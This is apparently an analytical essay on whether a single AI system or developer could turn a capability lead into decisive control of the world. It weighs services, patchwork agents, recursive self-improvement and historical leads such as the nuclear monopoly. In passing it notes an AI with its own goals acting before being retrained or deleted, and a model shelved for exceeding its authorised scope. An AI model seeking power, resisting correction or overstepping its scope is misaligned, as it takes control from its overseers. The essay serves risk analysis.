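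Requests still have to reach the right service, and Drexler described a way to route them without anything like a manager. A computer can represent every task and service as a point in a space with many dimensions, where similar ones are close together, and send each task to the nearest suitable service. If no suitable service is nearby, the task goes to a system that can quickly train a new one, and if that fails, to slower research systems that use more resources. The online retailer Alibaba was already using a similar method to recommend products from among billions of items.

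Drexler saw little reason to combine all AI services in one agent, a system that acts in the world to pursue goals. An excellent translation system might need to know a lot of chemistry, history and psychology, but its developers would optimise it to use that knowledge only for translation. A single agent that provided every service would be harder to build and test. Combining the services would also remove a useful safeguard, because separate systems can compete and look for faults in one another's designs.

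Drexler's most direct answer to the central control argument is that he expected only weak pressure to hand strategy over to machines. On battlefields and in markets, the need for fast reactions gives people a strong reason to let machines handle tactics. In strategy, the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and people can evaluate a machine's advice before acting on it. This is convincing for a decision such as whether to merge two companies, but much less so for the thousands of small decisions about what to test next, which probably account for most of the ten days in the example.

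Drexler also conceded that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe general agents, and that people who have the services could use them to build such an agent. He thought somebody would probably build general AI unless actively prevented, because so many people want it. A complete set of services would also include one that coordinated the others and gave users seamless access to them. To a customer, this would look much like Elliot's director. The coordinating service would not need long-term goals, which makes it less likely to seize power for itself, but the company that owned the best one could still pull ahead of everyone else. The services model therefore does more to address fears that an AI will seek power than fears that its owner will.

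### Whether the manager has to be general

Garfinkel suggested in his interview with Lempel and colleagues that specialised systems might stay ahead of general ones, partly because AI systems at the time were narrow. Even the system directing the others could be specialised, like the narrow manager of training runs that he described to Elliot.

A narrow system could plausibly manage the training of other systems, because training runs share a common measure. It could track how quickly each system's errors fell and move chips from the disappointing runs to the promising ones. It wouldn't need to understand contracts or customers. Many decisions at the top of a company have no such common measure. A director choosing between settling a lawsuit, delaying a product and redesigning a chip must compare options from quite different fields, and broad knowledge helps with that.

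Narrow managers will probably take over the parts of directing work where success is easy to measure. People or more general systems would keep the rest, so much of the controlling work would already be automated when a general system arrived. If narrow managers had already raised the share of automated work to 98 per cent, a general system that took over the remainder would triple the project's speed, from 34 to 100 times its speed without automation. If the share were 90 per cent, taking over the remainder would multiply the project's speed by 11.

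### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that people will not keep machines in an advisory role for long. He was responding to a proposal to build only tools, which give information and leave every action to a person. Google Maps is the standard example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it.

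Branwen's economic argument uses Amdahl's law. If waiting for a person's approval takes up half the time a trading firm needs to make a decision, better software can at most double the firm's speed, and its competitors will stop requiring approval. As the software improves, replacing people becomes more profitable, even if the replacement is worse in some respects. People can also become the weak point. In "advanced chess", where each player uses a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used their programs to check for blunders. Later they mostly chose among moves that the programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

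He also argued that acting makes a system better at learning. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the evidence is clear often needs far fewer patients than one with a fixed size. Similarly, an AI that can choose which data to study, how long to think and what experiment to run next can learn more from the same resources. Branwen added a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always limit itself to giving advice. He noted that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also doesn't account for the harm the agent's mistakes could do while it is learning.

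A separate post, *Tools want to become agents*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering how people use a planning tool. When someone asks the tool for the best plan within their means, those means include the tool itself, which may be the most capable thing they own. The best plan is therefore likely to give the tool a large part in carrying it out.

Acting may add less to intelligence than Branwen supposed, since language models get much of their ability from predicting text. Developers can then turn them into agents with comparatively little extra training and software. This hardly affects the economic argument, because customers still want their problems solved. Branwen accepted that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the change.

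His case supports only part of Elliot's. A trading program that buys and sells without approval is an agent, but it is also narrow. Competition gives companies a reason to automate their decisions, but many narrow agents could do this without one general system in charge.

### What general models have replaced

When Drexler wrote, developers usually built separate systems for typical AI services such as translation, image recognition and speech recognition. A single large model can now do all three, and can also write software, summarise reports and answer questions about the law. General models now do much of the language work that once needed a dedicated program for each task. Garfinkel's observation that AI systems were narrow was accurate in 2020 but no longer supports his conclusion.

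Specialised systems still lead in some fields. The strongest chess programs do nothing but play chess, and biologists use dedicated programs to predict the shapes of proteins. Price also favours specialised systems. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most advanced model costs too much for the great majority of tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. The paper also suggests that custom models may remain slightly cheaper even if the prices of advanced models fall a long way.

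Developers have also found ways to combine general and narrow systems. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe how a group of agents might write a financial report. An orchestrator, which divides up the job and assigns the parts, assigns one agent to search for market news and company filings, another to extract revenue and income from the documents, and a third, which can run code, to analyse the trends. The orchestrator then combines their results. Common standards make such groups easier to assemble. The Model Context Protocol lets a model connect to outside tools, and Agent2Agent lets agents pass work to one another.

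The specialists in a group like this may all be copies of the same general model with different instructions and tools. So specialisation has survived partly as a division of labour among general systems. A general model also doesn't need to play chess well if it can run a chess program and read off the move. Elliot's arrangement, in which a general system directs narrow tools, has become an ordinary commercial product. But it arrived as Garfinkel expected, with several companies extending what their models could direct over years.

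### General ability in a network of lesser agents

Tomašev and colleagues take this further with their patchwork AGI hypothesis. General ability might first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally able by itself, much as a research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. The agents would pass each task to whichever had the best skills or tools for it. They might follow a common plan, or buy and sell services in a market, where prices would coordinate their work.

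The paper supported the idea partly by pointing out that single agents still failed at long jobs, with most models having a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. That figure is out of date, since METR measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours for one model in 2026. Single models may therefore become general before a network is needed to make up for their gaps. The cost argument still holds, because a group of cheap specialists could still be cheaper to use than one very capable model.

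Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork could form gradually, as agents add skills, or suddenly, if somebody introduces an orchestrator that is much better at matching tasks to agents. A small calculation shows how it could form suddenly. Suppose a job has ten steps, each in a different field, and fails if any step goes wrong. Each agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time in its own field and 50 per cent in any other.

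| Steps that go to the right specialist | Success at each step | Success at the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.5% | 4% |
| 80% | 86% | 22% |
| 100% | 95% | 60% |

An orchestrator that always chose the right specialist would make the group 15 times more likely to finish the job than one that chose correctly half the time, even if no agent improved. Better choice of specialists is the most plausible way for central control to bring a real jump in performance. The orchestrator wouldn't have to be very general if it were excellent at judging what the other systems could do. It could also be fairly easy to copy, because much of the improvement might lie in software around the models.

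It would be hard to tell when such a network had become general. A company can test a single model before releasing it, but the agents in a network may belong to hundreds of owners. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and watching for stable clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for an economy of autonomous agents, acknowledges that its design couldn't detect such a cluster. The design monitors individual agents and pairs of agents but doesn't analyse the whole network.

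A patchwork could also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still count such a patchwork as general AI, in a weaker sense, if the machines set the objectives and hired people only for narrow expert or physical tasks. This would reverse Elliot's original picture, with people among the narrow tools.

### Strange intelligence

Elliot's step 2 assumes that one system can be more general than another in a way that makes it a better director. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that anyone can rank minds so simply. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call a system more general if it can achieve a broader range of goals in a broader range of environments. But there are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should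 count, so they conclude that there is "no sharp break between the narrow and the general."

The choice of weights can easily reverse a ranking. Suppose one system scores 90 at research and 40 at dealing with people, while another scores 60 and 80. If both skills count equally, the second is ahead by 70 to 65. If research counts three times as much, the first is ahead by 77.5 to 65. The overall ranking hardly matters to a company that wants a system to run its laboratories.

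Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", with superhuman skill in some areas, poor performance in others, and occasional mistakes that few people would make. They compare these mistakes with optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people lack general intelligence. If they are right, no system will have the human pattern of abilities before it surpasses people. A machine might be ready to set budgets years before anyone could trust it to settle a dispute between two departments. That is a good reason to expect control to be automated in stages, as Garfinkel did.

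Their argument still doesn't rule out a clear leader. A system that is better than all its rivals at everything that matters for directing a business ranks first however those abilities are weighted. Uneven abilities also matter less for a system in charge of tools, since it can use them, or hire people, to do what it does badly. But unevenness could make the final stage of automation abrupt. A director that can do everything except one essential task has to keep waiting for a person to do it, and once its developers automate that task, the whole operation may double in speed.

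### Who else has the tools

The worked example gives the general system all the tools it needs, but in practice most of them will belong to others. Suppose that all tools are equally fast, and that a group's output depends on how many tools it has and how fast its projects run. A newcomer whose projects run 53 times faster than at the start would need about 15 per cent of the world's tools to match everyone else's combined output if people still directed the others' projects. It would need about 40 per cent if the others had automated directors five times as fast as people, and half if their directors were as good as its own.

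These figures are crude because they treat the rest of the world as one group and ignore the quality of the work. But they show that the newcomer benefits most when powerful tools are widespread and almost everyone still directs them by hand. That could happen if the tools spread much faster than people's willingness to let machines make decisions. It is unlikely if companies automate the management of work about as fast as the work itself.

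Access to narrow systems also depends on their owners' terms. Common standards for connecting agents and tools let a newcomer rent these systems, so a small company with an excellent general system could quickly direct a large number of them. But the owners could raise their prices, limit how much the company uses or cut it off. A bank might let outside systems read its published reports but not move its money. A newcomer that could break into computers might get around such limits, but it would then have to defeat the defenders' tools.

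Drexler expected defenders to have their tools first. He argued that if very capable services come before general agents, a well-prepared world could use those services for security on a large scale and need not be vulnerable when an unsafe agent appears. Defenders would have to deploy the services in advance and let them act quickly. If an attacker's software finds a new weakness every hour and a security team needs a day to approve each repair, the team falls further behind every day, however good its tools are at writing repairs.

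The obvious precautions have the same drawback. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping markets of AI agents separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and having people check an agent's actions before they affect the outside world. Those checks would make it harder for a newcomer to take over other people's tools, but everyone who obeyed the rules would again have to wait for people to do the slow tenth of the work. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* raises a similar problem with safety certificates. If certification makes an agent slower and more expensive to run, agents that avoid it have a competitive advantage.

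## How long a lead would last and whether it would grow

Step 3 of Elliot's argument requires the most general system's lead over the next one to last or grow. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged such leads by comparing how long the takeoff lasts, meaning a project's climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with how far behind in time the next project is when the climb begins.

In Bostrom's terms, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. If the takeoff is fast, the first project will almost certainly complete it before another project's takeoff begins. If it is slow, several projects would probably be in takeoff at the same time. Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff could produce either outcome. A project that reached strong superintelligence months before the next might have enough time to stop its rivals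 and form a singleton.

To estimate how far behind the next project might be, he listed past races between states for strategically important technologies. These four show the range.

| Achievement | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
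| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |

The short gaps depend on what counts as catching up. The Soviet bomb of 1953 was a weaker design than the American one, and the Soviet Union didn't test a true equivalent until November 1955, three years after the American test. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, but the first American in space made a 15-minute flight that didn't reach orbit. The United States took another nine months to put an astronaut into orbit.

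Bostrom expected such gaps to persist unless rivals deliberately coordinated, because one team will happen to have better people or ideas, and a rival that chose a worse approach may need many months to switch.

### What a few months are worth

A short lead can matter a great deal without any jump in ability. Suppose that ability doubles every *D* months and that the follower is *L* months behind on the same path. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

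2^(*L*/*D*).

| Ability doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

METR's time horizon has recently doubled roughly every four months. At that pace, a developer three months ahead has a model that can complete tasks 1.7 times as long as its rival's can. That would win customers, but it seems far too small an advantage to dominate anyone. If the time horizon doubled every month, the same lead would mean tasks eight times as long. Being "months ahead," as Elliot puts it, is therefore alarming only if progress becomes several times faster.

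The formula can also convert a lead in ability into a lead in time. If the leader is *M* times as able as the follower and ability doubles every *D* months, the leader is *D* × log₂ *M* months ahead. A leader that is 1.7 times as able is three months ahead when ability doubles every four months, but only about three weeks ahead when it doubles every month.

When progress speeds up, what happens to a lead depends on where the follower's improvements come from. If the follower has to repeat all of the leader's work, it stays three months behind and the difference in ability grows. If both get most of their improvements from the same outside sources, the leader keeps only the advantage from its own secrets, and the gap in time shrinks.

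### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30 per cent chance that one project or one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Kokotajlo began with military history, claiming that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the most powerful state would have had about a 90 per cent chance of defeating the entire world of 30 years earlier. A chess player has similar odds against someone rated 400 points lower. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead should be enough when everything moves 10 times faster, and a lead of about four months when everything moves 100 times faster.

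To explain how anyone could stay that far ahead, he imagined projects that decide whether to publish each innovation for everyone to use or hoard it for themselves. The project with the largest hoard leads, even if the other projects together discover far more. This answers the objection that a leader would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined.

Kokotajlo thought that leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research, because people and their institutions would stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also thought a leader could go without sales for about five years. DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year.

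In his scenario, the leading companies stop publishing and one of them is a year ahead, though its lead shrinks to six months midway. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. But he had started by assuming that progress would be 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, which would make six months equal to only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

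He later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. A lead behaves the same way if each project relies entirely on its own discoveries. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

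For example, suppose a follower gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has hoarded 100 that the follower lacks. The leader is a year ahead. If research becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 100 ideas put the leader only about five weeks ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. The exception is a leader that produces a large share of all progress itself.

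A commenter asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and admitted that his model was rough. The question is a good one because the harm to a rival depends on how much better the leader is, not on when the rival will catch up. But a fixed hoard of ideas doesn't increase the leader's relative advantage over time, so the correction still removes Kokotajlo's main reason for expecting a small lead to become overwhelming.

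Kokotajlo still held part of his conclusion. He thought a single company that did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to gain a decisive advantage. If that company kept all its research secret and everyone else published theirs, it could use all of the research and its rivals could use 70 per cent, so it would have 1.4 times as much as they did. If four rivals each did 10 per cent in secret and the remaining 30 per cent was public, the leader could use 60 per cent and each rival 40 per cent. The initial advantage is modest in both cases, so his 30 per cent figure is plausible only if something makes that advantage grow.

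### How rivals catch up

A company that sells access to its best model helps its competitors. Their engineers can use the model to write code and plan experiments, so it can raise their research productivity as much as the leader's. Competitors can also train their own models on its answers, a form of copying called distillation. The leader can forbid this in its contracts, but it may struggle to tell a rival's questions from an ordinary customer's. If the company keeps the model to itself, it gives up revenue that would have paid for more chips.

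Copying also gets easier once people know that something is possible. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay on whether early leads in AI compound, cites DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. Its Chinese developer, working under American export controls, appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost by using its hardware more efficiently. Employees who change jobs also take methods with them, and many developers buy chips from the same few suppliers, so a faster chip soon helps all of them.

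The leader also has advantages. Kokotajlo's review mentions that being known as the leader attracts talent and investment, that large companies lobby for rules that keep newcomers out, and that a popular product supplies its owner with more data. A rich leader can also outbid others for chips. A follower that learns all of the leader's methods will still be behind if the leader owns twice as much hardware.

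RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that has become self-reinforcing. Better AI earns more money as businesses deploy it, the money pays for better AI, and eventually followers can no longer catch up through policy or competition. DeepSeek's test scores don't prove convergence, since a rival can copy a model without acquiring its owner's customers and data centres. But competitors and governments have years to respond, because a company has to find customers, collect their money and put up buildings before reinvestment strengthens its lead.

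### When research speeds itself up

A faster feedback loop could run inside a single laboratory. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI systems could do all the research at an AI company while its hardware stayed the same. The systems would improve their own software, so the same chips could run more or better automated researchers, which would improve the software further. But improvements would also get harder to find.

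They illustrated this contest with one automated researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If those later doublings instead take three papers and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress then accelerates and, in the model, becomes infinite after eight months. The limits of real software would stop the acceleration well before that point.

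A single number, *r*, determines which of these happens. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort ever spent on it. Each doubling of software requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last, and twice as many researchers do the work. It therefore takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last one. When *r* is above 1, this is less than 1 and each doubling is quicker than the one before.

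To see how a lead would change under the same formula, suppose the leader's first doubling takes 30 days and a follower with equal hardware starts the same process a month later, without copying anything from the leader.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Leader's advantage after its 1st doubling | After its 3rd | After its 6th | Days until its 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
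| 0.5 | 2 | 2 times | 1.1 times | 1.02 times | 1,890 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.15 times | 429 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times | 180 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2 times | 3.3 times | 11 times | 90 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2 times | 3.9 times | 18 times | 76 |

The follower is a month behind throughout. If *r* is 0.7, the leader's advantage shrinks to 15 per cent after 14 months. If *r* is 3, it grows from 2 times to 18 times in under seven weeks. Elliot's argument depends on this kind of growth, which turns a small lead into a large one without any jump. It also makes theft very valuable, because a follower that stole the leader's latest software on day 76 would close almost the whole gap at once.

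Eth and Davidson estimated *r* from past research. For image recognition, their central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for related fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic puzzles. They raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out some improvements, such as new abilities. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing computing power for experiments, and the automated researchers in their scenario would not. They put the chance of an accelerating explosion under these conditions at 30 to 60 per cent.

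Training time could also slow the loop. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the last, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. At 75 per cent, they will fit into eight months. Eth and Davidson therefore expected training to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. Such a delay could still decide a race between companies, because a follower a few months behind would have time to steal or rediscover what it lacked.

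### Diminishing returns and scarce computing power

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement would accelerate for long. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas get harder to find, that some part of the process will become a bottleneck, and that chips and energy run into physical limits. He adds that large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in machines' abilities, as in chess.

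Thorstad's best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But an 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of the workforce, and density doubled many times over the same period. Davidson estimates that *r* is about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for AI chips, although both figures may be somewhat too high. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find while *r* stays well above 1. Thorstad's point about small gains in performance is harder to answer, because it concerns how much difference a doubling of software makes, and 18 times as many automated researchers might be far less than 18 times as dangerous.

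The argument about bottlenecks depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Researchers with few chips can choose their experiments more carefully and run smaller ones, but they eventually have to test their ideas. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below 1, the scarcity eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are.

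Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their results were contradictory. The elasticity was 2.58 when they measured computing power in raw operations, but about zero when they measured it by how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model.

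How much extra researchers speed up progress depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. Suppose the two matter equally at first, and the number of researchers then rises a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2.58, effective research effort rises about 330-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5 it doesn't quite double, and with zero it doesn't rise at all.

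The answers conflict because the price of a calculation fell steeply while the best models grew even faster. Companies bought far more calculations per employee, which suggests they were substituting computing for people. But a full-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and companies didn't replace such experiments with people. Whitfill and Wu couldn't tell which interpretation was right. They had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. A later estimate for OpenAI suggests that in 2024 experiments took about 90 per cent of its research and development computing and final training runs only 10 per cent. If the proportion also changed over the years, the estimate of zero substitution could be badly wrong.

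Neither estimate rules out a loop that starts and then stalls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that the kind of improvement matters. Better AI can do the same research tasks more efficiently, or it can take over tasks that only people could do before. Efficiency gains alone bring diminishing returns if research still has to wait for people. The paper's model omits the computing power used for experiments, so it can't settle the dispute about bottlenecks.

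### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. In their model, this happens if the product of three quantities is above 1:

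- the return to research, which plays the same role as *r* and which they put at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year;
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the number of index points that a given proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency adds, which they put at about 6.5.

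The acceleration is therefore self-sustaining if one more index point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive (1 ÷ 6.5).

One estimate of the actual gain compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive, whereas early in 2025 there was no clear evidence of any gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. To meet the threshold, the staff would have had to become about nine times as productive.

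Cunningham and colleagues think even 9 per cent is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point. Labour is also only one input to research, so making an engineer faster doesn't speed up research by the same factor.

The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, however, and the gain from each new model has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold improvement had come from the last eight points, it would be 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. Other figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected also show rapid change:

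- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In a comparison of decisions about what to do next in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Models from 2025 had managed 50 per cent.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

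Lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, and a company's growing use of AI may only reflect lower prices. In tests of AI research, models generally beat people at well-defined optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging. Such uneven progress could produce a short spurt. For example, if two stages of training cost the same and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by nearly half, then stops falling until something makes the other stage cheaper.

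A spurt could still widen a lead while it lasted. Cunningham and colleagues warn that companies with fairly small differences in technical skill could end up with large differences in power. They also think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate narrowly, in tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than broadly. Such a leader would have much better algorithms than its rivals but might not have a better manager for a hospital or an army. This weakens the link between step 3 and the general director that Elliot imagined.

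Garfinkel raised another problem with stories in which one system improves itself past all the others. Many people and, increasingly, many AI systems contribute to AI research. For one system to contribute more than all the others combined, it must already be far more capable than they are. These stories therefore assume the jump in capability that they are meant to explain.

This is a strong objection to a lone machine in a world of ordinary software. It is weaker against a company that runs a million copies of the best model, reads everyone else's papers and publishes nothing. That company only has to use its own discoveries faster than its closest rival does, even if the rest of the world makes more discoveries in total. Its rivals will have automated researchers too, so its lead will grow only if *r* is above 1 in practice and it can keep its software secret during the critical months.

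### Gaps between released models

GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the early summer of 2026, and the median model stayed at the top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at just over three months.

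How long a model holds the top score is an imperfect guide to the size of a lead. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on 31 March 2025 with a score of 144.6 and lost it 16 days later to OpenAI's o3, which scored 147.1. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that difference equals about two months of progress, so o3 was further ahead than the 16 days might suggest. The next model on the list is OpenAI's o3-pro, which shows that a company can keep the lead when its top model is replaced.

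The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro runs from 142.6 to 147.3, a range that corresponds to four months of progress. The index therefore can't reliably rank two models that are a few weeks apart. If the typical lead is about seven weeks and ability doubles every four months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.3.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit a leader's advantage. Epoch AI estimates that the best of them are about four months behind the best models of any kind. If ability doubles every four months, a developer with no access to secret research could start from a model half as able as the leader's. The true lag may be longer, because Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to do well on particular tests. The lag could also grow if the leading companies sold less access to their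 models, since open developers would have fewer good answers to train on.

### Leads that outsiders can't see

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and in 2026 some of the most capable models were not generally available. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave selected partners access before its public release to find and fix software weaknesses. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The timing suggests that a restricted model can already make a considerable difference to those who have it, though Epoch doesn't prove that the model found these vulnerabilities.

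In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. How much the model added to OpenAI's lead would depend on whether the company trusted it enough to use it for research.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies could use their best systems to automate their own research long before releasing them, if they released them at all. Progress could then accelerate inside one company without outsiders noticing, and the company could gain a great deal of power before any government could respond.

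Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day, but one has used its model internally for four months and the other for one. If both have kept improving at the same rate, the company that waited longer is three months ahead. If ability doubled every month, its unreleased system would be eight times as able as its rival's, although the published scores would be identical.

Because companies may be hiding their best models, their short times at the top are weak evidence that none could pull away. Secrecy doesn't automatically favour the front-runner, though, since its rivals' hidden models may be just as good. To tell whether one company was pulling away, outsiders would need to know when each began using its best model and how much of its research that model does. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish similar figures, including the share of their technical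 advances that AI produces and how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

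## From a technical lead to control of the world

Step 4 of Elliot's argument is the move from a lead in AI to control of the world. Bostrom's term "singleton" covers several different kinds of winner: an AI system that acts for itself, whatever its owners wanted; a company or state that commands an obedient system; or a coalition of governments or AI systems that settles its members' differences and then acts as one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the anarchy of international relations with a hierarchy, but that a superintelligence outside human control "might itself become the hierarch."

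The brain-in-a-box argument only works if the winner is an AI system or its owner, because only their power would come from one system's lead. A coalition can form even when nobody is ahead. An owner already has resources, such as a state's soldiers, taxes and territory, or a large AI company's money, lawyers and data centres. A system acting for itself has to get all of these from other people before its owners switch it off.

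Whoever holds the lead needs four things to go right:

1. The lead gives it an advantage that it can use against others.
2. It chooses to use that advantage.
3. Nobody deters it or stops it in time.
4. The order it sets up lasts.

If each of the four steps had a 70 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four happening would be only about 24 per cent.

### The American nuclear monopoly

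The largest military lead of the twentieth century didn't produce anything like a singleton. For about four years after July 1945, only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and, in 1948, blockaded West Berlin.

One reason is that the lead was hard to use. The United States had nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, and it would have had to deliver them with propeller-driven bombers. American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe in any war. The other reason is that American leaders chose not to try, although some people wanted them to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal for a preventive strike on the Soviet Union. The American government instead proposed an international authority to control atomic energy in 1946, but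 the Soviet Union rejected the proposal.

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not use it to take control of the world. But this is only one case, and the country was a democracy whose people had just come out of a war. Stalin might have behaved differently with the same monopoly. An AI system with goals of its own might also have a stronger motive to act than President Truman did, since its developers could retrain or delete it if they discovered those goals.

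An AI lead could also be broader than a lead in nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the greatest danger is the ability to invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else, rather than any particular weapon. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 gave no such general advantage, since it didn't help the United States build tanks, break codes or persuade allies.

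### Other countries' nuclear weapons

A leader today would face rivals that can retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a simple model of that situation. Suppose that a surprise attack costs *I* to carry out and destroys the enemy's whole arsenal with probability π. If it fails, the enemy's retaliation does damage *D*. If waiting brings neither gain nor loss, attacking is worthwhile only when the value of winning is greater than

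(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

To see what AI would have to achieve, suppose the enemy has ten hidden submarines, each able to do the full damage alone. Suppose also that the attacker loses 100 units if the enemy retaliates and 1 unit from the attack itself, and that its chance of finding and sinking each submarine doesn't depend on what happens to the others.

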